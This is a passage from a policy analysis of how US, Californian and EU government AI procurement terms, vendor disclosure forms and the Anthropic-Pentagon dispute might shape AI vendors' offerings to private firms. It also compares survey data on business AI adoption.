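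An agency that pays $1 for ChatGPT can't threaten to withhold much money. The vendor presumably accepts that price because it hopes for larger sales later, so the agency's bargaining power comes from its future spending. The agency should bargain early, because its threat to leave becomes less believable once thousands of employees have built ChatGPT into their work.

The newer deals charge agencies by usage. From October 2026, OpenAI gives agencies half off its usage prices with no minimum purchase, under a 27-month agreement. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, notes that the agreement came as deals with other AI companies were about to expire. Anthropic then agreed to a 40 percent discount on usage, also with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

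This could strengthen agencies' position. If an agency's staff use $10 million worth of ChatGPT a year at list prices, OpenAI now earns $5 million from the agency and would notice losing it. The agency can also stop using the product without paying a penalty. But heavy use makes an agency both a valuable customer and a dependent one, and nobody can yet tell which effect will be stronger.

GSA also got OpenAI to accept its AI terms, which are meant to safeguard government data. This suggests that a customer can negotiate terms even when it pays almost nothing. But OpenAI already promises all ChatGPT Enterprise customers that it won't train its models on their data, so a bank can already get at least that protection. A discount is even weaker evidence of a spillover, since a lower price for agencies doesn't make a bank's AI safer.

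### AI that never goes through a tender

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, but American cities get much of their AI without signing a new one. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They concluded that cities acquire most AI tools without a competitive tender.

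An employee can often buy a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card, and one city's pilot of generative AI cost $5. Companies also donate software, as Palantir did when it gave New Orleans a predictive policing tool. A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which saves time but often leaves no chance to add terms. OpenAI's latest deal is open to state, local and tribal governments, and a small city that joined would get GSA's discount but might have little say over the other terms.

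Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, they increasingly do this without telling the public or city staff. Six of the 19 employees told Johnson and colleagues about trouble disabling AI features in software their cities needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. It could do this because other services can host its meetings, but replacing its email and document software would be much harder.

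### What cities asked for and what they got

When cities did ask vendors for information, they often failed to get it. Vendors wouldn't say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train models on city data. They often said the answers were trade secrets. One city that couldn't reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

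Some vendors were more helpful. A company that sold autonomous drones explained where its technology performed poorly, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places. The policy made the city's use of the drones more responsible but did not make other customers' drones safer.

Part of the problem was that some cities gave their reviewers no authority to stop a purchase, and a vendor has little reason to answer hard questions if it expects to make the sale anyway. An IT director whom the study calls Rebecca asked a vendor about its model's performance and was told that the answer was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase, so she was able to reject the product, and she did. Employees in other cities did similar reviews without that authority, and many deals went ahead although the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

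Johnson and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, and most came from medium-sized or large cities, so smaller towns may well have even less bargaining power. They didn't interview vendors. Many employees described refusals, but interviews can't show how often vendors refuse.

Contracts don't measure bargaining power well either. Kim and Kesari counted the provisions in state AI contracts and found few on transparency or fairness, but they also found that only 3 percent dealt with cybersecurity, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Governments have cared about cybersecurity for decades, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that vendors refused to agree to more.

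European buyers face some of the same problems. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reports that British councils worry that poor purchasing could entrench a few large technology companies and leave councils with fewer options. For the 2026 paper "It's Just a Wild, Wild West", Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh interviewed buyers, vendors and procurement experts in Britain and the EU. The paper identifies six promising purchasing practices, according to the abstract quoted in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Interviewing both buyers and vendors is a good way to find such practices, but it is less suited to showing that a practice made vendors change what they sell. A review in the CHI 2026 map says that the paper's impact depends on whether public buyers can put its recommendations into practice.

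### Pooling demand through the GovAI Coalition

A city with little bargaining power can join others. San José's GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It has since grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations, and over 50 vendors take part in its activities.

The coalition pools demand through a shared vendor form and standard contract clauses. The form, called the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about matters such as training data, testing and intended use. A vendor can fill it out once and give the same document to every member, so each additional city takes less work to satisfy. The contract clauses require a vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix those that happen, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system.

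Members don't bargain as a group, though. Each city signs its own contract, and most cities in Johnson and colleagues' study planned to adopt only the clauses they considered most important. This flexibility probably helped the coalition attract so many members, but it also means a vendor can face different demands in each city.

The FactSheet has changed what vendors write. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology to score how much each sheet disclosed. Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 sheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, and one vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

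More than half of the sheets, 21, gave no performance results. Most of these named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested its system on a publicly available dataset, so a city couldn't easily compare products. A claim of 90 percent accuracy in internal testing doesn't help much if nobody outside the company knows what the test contained. Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent.

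Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Vendors had several reasons for saying little on the sheets. Some feared that competitors would read them, since completed sheets can become public. Others saw the sheet mainly as a chance to advertise. Vendors that build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, often didn't know how that company had trained it, so a city could not get that information by pressing them harder.

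The researchers volunteered in the coalition while studying it, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, but think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. One agency employee described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The researchers say such exchanges let the agency and the vendor improve the system over time, but they give no example of a feature that changed.

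The coalition has therefore shown that public buyers can get vendors to fill in a form, which vendors usually have to do to join. There is no good evidence that any vendor retrained a model or redesigned a product because of the form. Private companies can read some of the completed forms in the coalition's public registry, but for now they would learn more about what a tool is meant to do than how well it works.

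### A standard for the buying process

IEEE, an international engineering association, has published IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard for buying AI that treats the purchase as a way to manage risk. According to *The Procurement Blindfold*, by neuralhorizons, the buyer defines the problem it wants to solve, evaluates vendors, negotiates the contract, and then monitors whether the vendor keeps to it.

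The standard could help a city that doesn't know what to ask. It might also have prevented some of the regrets that employees described to Johnson and colleagues about contracts their cities wished they had negotiated differently. Firms could adopt the standard more easily than Canada's questionnaire, because a bank buying a fraud model follows much the same steps as a benefits agency.

But the standard only tells buyers what to do, so a vendor can still decline to describe its training data or accept an audit. It would increase buyers' power mainly if enough of them followed it that vendors began to expect the same questions from everyone. The standard is new, and there is no clear sign yet that vendors have changed anything because of it.

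### Separate versions for government

The largest AI companies already sell separate versions of their products, so Polsky and Doty's claim that firms can't sell different products to different jurisdictions doesn't hold for all customers. If it did, the small size of the public market would matter less.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that US agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud, including one reserved for government. Anthropic announced Claude Gov for national security customers in June 2025, saying the models were better at handling classified material and less likely to refuse to work with it. Google sells Gemini for Government.

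ChatGPT Gov is mainly another way to reach OpenAI's usual models. If an agency persuaded OpenAI to fix a fault in one of those models, a bank would probably get the fix too. But if the agency asked for tighter control over who can see its data, OpenAI could provide that in the government version alone. Claude Gov behaves differently from Anthropic's commercial models, so Anthropic can evidently adjust a model for one group of customers without changing it for the rest.

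A vendor can give customers different hosting, security settings or refusals at little cost. Training a second large model from scratch would cost much more, so public buyers' conditions on how a vendor trains and tests its main model are more likely to reach private customers. But vendors are least willing to discuss training and testing with cities.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all its customers to make sure it complied. It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. This partly supports Polsky and Doty, since Anthropic treated all its customers alike when it had to act. But the government was using its power as a regulator rather than as a buyer.

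### What would count as real leverage

A convincing case that public buyers influence vendors would start with a vendor that had refused a request or charged extra for it. Suppose OpenAI didn't warn customers before it changed a model, GSA required a warning as a condition of buying, and OpenAI then gave the warning to every business customer. If rivals with few public customers didn't do the same, GSA's demand would be the most likely cause. If OpenAI and its rivals all made the change in the same month, complaints from banks or a new law might explain it better.

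Researchers could look for such cases without seeing confidential contracts. They could compare the standard business terms and release notes that vendors publish before and after a public deal. The GovAI Coalition could ask vendors to update their FactSheets every year and check whether the answers about testing improve, especially after a city has turned a product down. Rebecca's refusal would be a good first case to study. Nobody has reported whether the vendor she rejected later disclosed its model's performance to another customer or sold the product to a city that didn't ask for that information.

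## What governments have demanded of AI vendors since 2025

GSA's standard clause for language models, in force since 19 October 2026, requires vendors to tell agencies within seven days about a change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. This is one of many conditions that governments have set since 2025. Some, such as testing, count as responsible use by almost anyone's definition. Others mainly protect the government's own data, and people disagree about whether a few of them make AI more responsible.

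### The federal rules behind the clause

GSA's clause grew out of M-25-22, the White House's purchasing memorandum of April 2025. The memorandum requires contracts to protect agency data, allow regular testing, and keep agencies from becoming too dependent on one vendor. Contracts for high-impact AI must also ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21, such as human oversight.

These are recognisably conditions for responsible use, but the memorandum doesn't cover intelligence agencies or national security systems. Vought also mostly left contract wording to each agency, so a vendor could face different terms from every department until somebody wrote a common clause.

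### Truth-seeking and neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

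In December, OMB told agencies to put the principles into new contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. A vendor must supply at least four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that violate the principles

Large AI developers already publish most of this, so the minimum requires little more of them. An agency can also ask for bias test results or details of any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

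A bank would also want a chatbot that tells the truth and admits when it isn't sure. Neutrality is harder to define. Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, for example, so a vendor that trains its model to stress either answer could be accused of building in an ideology. The neutrality principle is also about political slant, which is different from the bias that worries most benefit applicants. A politically neutral model could still wrongly flag one ethnic group for fraud more often than another.

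Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Vendors that test their own neutrality by their own definition will probably pass. Hickok also criticised OMB for doing little about contracts that agencies had already signed.

### GSA's first draft

GSA released the first draft of its AI contract clause in March 2026. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman called it the most comprehensive attempt yet to define what federal contractors must do when they supply AI.

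GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) included several terms that a private customer might want. The vendor had to provide a summary of the steps the system took to reach an answer, including the sources it used. The vendor also had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor update. Agencies could run their own tests on the system at any time without showing the vendor the questions.

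Other terms would have given the government unusual freedom. Vendors would have had to license their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the AI could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". However, vendors would not have had to retrain a model to comply, so a vendor would apparently have had to remove a filter that blocked requests to track individuals, but could have kept a model trained to decline them.

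The draft also banned foreign AI, down to individual components, and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma.

### What changed, and who had asked for it

GSA published a narrower draft in June and asked for comments before taking further action. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the revisions to strong objections from industry. GSA then received more than 75 comments. It issued the final text in late September, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

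The table compares the first draft with later versions. Its last column names people and groups who had asked for something similar or objected to the earlier wording, but they may not have caused the change.

| Subject | March draft | Later text | Who had pressed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Limited in June to the purposes of the contract | Contractors |
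| Foreign AI | Banned | A preference for American AI from June; the final text eases the rules for fully open models | Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, on open models |
| Political neutrality | Vendor must make commercial efforts to keep AI free of "ideological dogmas" | Vendor must make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Civil liberties groups, contractors |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Vendor answers for any company whose AI it uses | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data | Nvidia |
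| Summary of the system's steps | Required | Required where the system records them, with best efforts otherwise | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement |
| Information about how agencies use AI | Broad definition of government data | A test of whether it reveals how the government works | Tillipman |
| Vendor's liability if a contract ends for cause | Reasonable shutdown costs, with no limit | At most 25 percent of the order | Unclear |
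| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time | No sign that vendors wanted this |

The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted further changes for companies that release "open-weight" models (PSC (2026)). Anyone can download such a model, but its training data and code aren't public. GSA met this request only in part, because it relaxed the foreign-control rules only for fully open models, whose training data and code are public too. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, but GSA kept it.

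The government kept more of the neutrality requirement than the table suggests. It can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must supply documents about the unbiased AI principles on request. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman says GSA had limited options because the executive order still binds it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

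Vendors won changes to many of the terms they disliked most. Notice of changes, time to try a new model and the right to run tests all remained, probably because they were less burdensome to vendors than an unlimited licence would have been.

### How much of the final clause is about responsible use

The clause helps more with testing than with the other usual safeguards for responsible AI use. The summary of steps helps an employee review an answer, and the vendor's documents help an agency complete its impact assessment. But the agency receives those documents in confidence, so they do little to inform the public. Even the March draft, the broadest version, gave benefits applicants no way to challenge a decision.

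In June, GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data within" large language models, which is more accurate. The clause mostly protects the government as a customer. That is a reasonable aim because agencies hold a lot of private information, but it is narrower than responsible use.

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It doesn't cover other kinds of AI. If the Socure model that checks identities for both Login.gov and a bank doesn't use a language model, the clause doesn't benefit either customer.

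### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling.

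Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would respect its two limits. It said current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI could do. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a vendor shouldn't restrict lawful military operations. Officials also worried that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved. They cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

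The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set limits on AI use beyond what the law requires. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic's supporters could reply that the company had declined the new terms openly and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

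According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, in measures taken on 27 February and 3 March. The Justice Department later told the court that the measures were narrower, and that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*).

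### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviews each designation. The federal court in California blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August it set aside one of the designations and ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The judge called the government's written record of its reasons "slim".

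The case over the other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

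On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

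Both rulings can legally stand, because the law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly than the law in the appeals case. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motives. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

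On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would agree, because it had overturned similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The designation remains in effect.

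Anthropic is still an approved supplier elsewhere in the government. On 27 October, a month after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, GSA announced its expanded agreement for agencies to buy Claude. Wilkinson reported that the company's relations with civilian officials seemed solid.

### What private customers did

Anthropic told the court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their business after the government acted. This is some of the most direct evidence that firms respond to government signals about AI. But Anthropic was trying to show that the government had harmed it, so it had reason to emphasise the losses, and customers who asked to pause may not have ended their contracts. One hundred is also a tiny share of the more than 300,000 business customers the company reported in September 2025, although some of those 100 may have been large.

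These customers weren't necessarily following the government's example either. A defence contractor that dropped Claude may have thought Anthropic's limits were sensible but feared losing military work. Others may have worried that Anthropic would be in court for years. Neither reason would lead a bank to copy a benefits agency's appeals process.

The government also punished a vendor for limiting how customers could use its AI. Many people would call a ban on mass surveillance responsible use, while the Pentagon's supporters would say that elected officials should decide such questions. Other vendors could conclude that refusing a powerful customer is expensive. If that makes them less willing to put limits in their contracts, the government will have pushed the whole market in the opposite direction from the one that advocates of caution by public agencies want.

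### California and the European Union

In 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to write purchasing guidelines for generative AI. The resulting rules require vendors to disclose generative AI in what they sell to the state, and departments to assess its risks before they buy.

In March 2026, a month after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Newsom signed another order. It gave state officials 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would explain how they prevent illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also required the state's information security chief to review federal supply-chain designations independently, so that California could keep buying from a company it considered wrongly designated.

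A vendor selling to both California and the federal government may have to convince the state that it has reduced harmful bias and federal officials that it hasn't built in an ideology. The same product can often meet both requirements. But if a vendor adjusts a résumé-screening tool because it ranks women too low, California might regard the change as a safeguard, while a federal official could suspect an ideological judgement. OMB's option to ask vendors about changes made for other governments could reveal such cases.

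The European Union has taken a third approach. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written optional model contract clauses that any public body can attach to an AI purchase. The group based them on standard terms from the city of Amsterdam and published an updated version in March 2025. A full set covers high-risk AI, and a lighter set covers other systems.

The full set closely follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The vendor must manage risks, check its data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must also help the public body explain individual decisions to the people affected, which would do more for a rejected benefits applicant than anything in GSA's clause.

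The EU's clauses may also appeal to private firms because they are based on a law that will bind those firms too. A bank that uses them in a credit-scoring contract, for example, gets a head start on its own duties. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027, so a city can use the clauses to get similar protection earlier. However, there is little evidence of how many public bodies use the clauses, let alone private firms.

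| | US federal government | California | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Government data, accuracy, political neutrality | Illegal content, harmful bias, civil rights | Compliance with the AI Act |
| AI covered | Language models, under GSA's clause | Mainly generative AI in the 2023 rules; AI vendors more broadly in the 2026 order | High-risk and other AI |
| Is it mandatory? | Yes, in the GSA contracts it covers | Yes for disclosure; certifications only proposed in the order | No |
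| Help for people affected | Little | Indirect | Explanations of individual decisions |

### Whether private buyers are copying the federal clause

At least one adviser thinks private companies should copy GSA. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post from 27 November, recommends that companies borrow the structure of GSA's clause when they next renew an AI contract. Law Zava, who writes about how organisations run AI, would start with the right to use a new model alongside the old one. Without that right, a company knows its current model will disappear but can't tell whether the replacement can do the same work.

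Zava would also copy the right to test the system that employees use, since a demonstration version may behave differently. Its list also includes a record of deleted data, including any customised models, and the summary of an AI agent's steps. Zava notes the clause's sensible warning that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A bank that treated it as one could give a rejected customer a false explanation.

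This would be an example of the copying channel, but so far it is only a recommendation, published less than six weeks after the clause took effect, and no company is known to have followed it. A small firm that copies the clause still needs the vendor to agree to it, and Zava also warns readers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

On some points, vendors already offered more than the government asked for. Zava reports that on 30 September Anthropic told developers it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, and recommended a successor. All developers therefore got 61 days' notice, about twice the 30-day trial period that GSA asks for. A bank that copied GSA's 30 days could end up asking for less than it already gets.

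The requirement for a summary of steps is more likely to produce a real spillover. If a system can't produce one when the contract begins, the vendor must make its best efforts to develop the feature. A vendor that builds it for GSA may well include it in the product it sells to banks.

### What happens when the administration changes

Contract standards for AI can be short-lived. The Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, applied to tenders issued from 23 March 2025. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced it 11 days later, on 3 April. OMB's instructions on the unbiased AI principles expire in December 2027 unless its director extends them.

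GSA's clause is also easy to undo. GSA adopted it as a "deviation" from its own regulations, which lasts until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. GSA plans to begin formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments. A later administration could change a formal rule, but would normally have to go through rulemaking again.

Most of the Biden administration's rules on agencies' use of AI survived the change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article about the Biden and Trump rules, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into working procedures. A new administration may find procedures such as inventories and impact assessments useful even if it disagrees with the principles.

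Officials can also change what a clause means without rewriting it. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the duty to prioritise "objectivity" broadly. The next administration could apply the same words to the opposite political views.

This uncertainty weakens vendors' reasons to change their products. Suppose a feature that the government requires would cost a vendor $20 million to build and earn it an extra $8 million a year from public customers while the requirement lasts. The vendor would need two and a half years to recover the money. If it expects the requirement to last only two years, it will build the feature only if private customers also want it or the government pays more.

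A private company that had copied GSA's terms into its own contract would keep them whoever was president, at least until the contract ended.

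## Whether firms adopt AI too fast for public standards to reach them

GSA's clause took effect more than 18 months after the White House memorandum it implements. By then about a quarter of American businesses were using AI, and most of them had probably started before GSA published a first draft. A bank that has already chosen a fraud model, signed the contract and trained its staff has less reason to study a federal standard than a bank that is still deciding.

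### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the Bureau's data. Most of that growth came after early May. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17 and 20 percent from December until then.

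European statistics offices, which mostly leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, report higher figures. In Germany, 37 percent of firms used AI in 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier (Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)). INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio electrónico en las empresas* gives 33.6 percent for Spain. Finland reached 55 percent, up 17 points from the year before (Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026)). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that use rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026. A separate British government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers firms of all sizes. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate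 businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that use in that survey doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent.

International figures are older. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, 20.0 percent of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, reports an OECD figure of just over 20 percent for 2025, up from 14.2 percent in 2024.

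American firms appear to use AI less than German and Finnish ones, but surveys of workers suggest otherwise. ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43 percent of US workers said they used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36 percent in Britain and fewer in Germany. Differences in the questions put to firms probably explain much of the gap in firms' reported use. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the past two weeks, whereas the British and Finnish surveys cover several types of AI, which may remind managers of software they wouldn't otherwise have counted.

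Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly affect the measured rate of AI adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the figure was about 30 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that it had reached 40.7 percent by October. Since 19 October the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, so the next results may be hard to compare with these.

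Other American measures count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from senior executives, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites records from Ramp, a payments company.

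| US measure | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms, according to their executives | Published in early 2026 | About 78% |

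The first measure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Executives may count one team's chatbot as use by the whole firm. A company that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to reject loan applications. No row shows how many firms use AI to make decisions about people, which is the kind of use most public safeguards are for.

### Where agencies are not behind

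These surveys of firms leave out government departments. The Swedish version of the EU survey also leaves out banks and insurers, so it can't show how fast they are adopting AI.

The US federal government is well ahead of private business by the Census Bureau's test, which counts any use of AI in any function. Brookings counted AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025, including all the largest civilian departments, while about 59 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees still reported no AI use in October 2026. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 percent of the 87 that replied had deployed AI. That was about three times the share of British firms at the time, though most of the government bodies are much larger than a typical firm.

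GSA's deals also give millions of federal employees access to AI tools, although some may never log in. No official survey seems to use the same questions to measure how heavily agencies and firms use AI, which limits how far the two can be compared. But agencies have clearly been quicker to start using AI than to finish the rules for buying it.

### How speed weakens a standard

If no firm stopped using AI in the meantime, 70 percent of the American businesses that used it in early October 2026 were already using it in November 2025, four months before GSA's first draft. Firms with monthly chatbot subscriptions can easily change their minds, but others have signed contracts that last years. If these contracts last three years and equal numbers come up for renewal each month, half of the customers would have signed in the 18 months between the memorandum and the clause, when there was no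 federal clause to copy. The last of their contracts would run until October 2029.

The habits a firm forms around an AI system can last longer than the contract for it. If a bank plans for appeals when it first buys a fraud model, it can budget for the staff to handle them. If it adds appeals two years later, it has to hire people for work that the software was supposed to eliminate and tell its board that the savings will be smaller than promised. GOSIP, the government's networking standard, faced a similar problem because it arrived when people already had protocols that worked.

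Delay can also make vendors less willing to add a safeguard to the product that everyone buys. In the earlier model of a vendor's choice, building a separate government version becomes cheaper once the vendor grows large enough. If the safeguard costs 1 percent of private profit and a separate version costs 30, that happens once private profit passes 3,000. A vendor that starts at 900 and doubles its private profit every year gets there in about 21 months. An agency could therefore get the safeguard into the product the bank buys by demanding it now, but not by demanding it two years later. This assumes that the cost of a separate version doesn't grow too.

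The technology also changes while officials write the rules. The table lists the federal purchasing rules alongside some of the main models companies released in the same months.

| Date | Federal purchasing rules | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April to May 2025 | White House purchasing memorandum | OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| August to November 2025 | No common clause yet | GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 |
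| December 2025 | Instructions on unbiased AI | GPT-5.2 |
| March to June 2026 | GSA's first and second drafts | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| October 2026 | GSA's clause takes effect | GPT-6 Astra in use |

A company that chose a model when the memorandum came out had probably replaced it at least once before the clause took effect. Many companies had also moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. Agents raise different problems because a person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while an agent may send a mistaken payment before anyone checks.

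Some rules stay useful longer than others. A right to test a new model before relying on it is as useful for GPT-6 as it was for GPT-5, whereas a rule that applies only to language models may not cover the next kind of AI. Frequent releases can also help a standard that arrives late, because customers have to re-examine their AI each time a model is replaced. A bank that has to retest its fraud software when a vendor retires the old model could adopt another organization's testing procedure at that point, if it knows of one.

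### How speculative private adoption is

No official survey records what evidence firms had before buying a tool, so nobody knows how much private adoption is speculative. But many firms seem to have started without a clear plan. Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025* (2025) reports that a significant share of firms using AI lack "clearly defined purposes" for it. In Spain, 60 percent of businesses that use AI are still experimenting and only 6 percent report significant use, according to Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026). The ONS found that only 10 percent of British firms using AI used it extensively.

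The results so far are modest too. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives still expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the next three years.

Much of this experimenting is harmless. Letting employees try a free chatbot commits little of the firm's money and is a sensible way to find out whether the tool works. Trying a tool on real loan applicants without measuring its errors is riskier, but these surveys don't separate the two kinds of trial.

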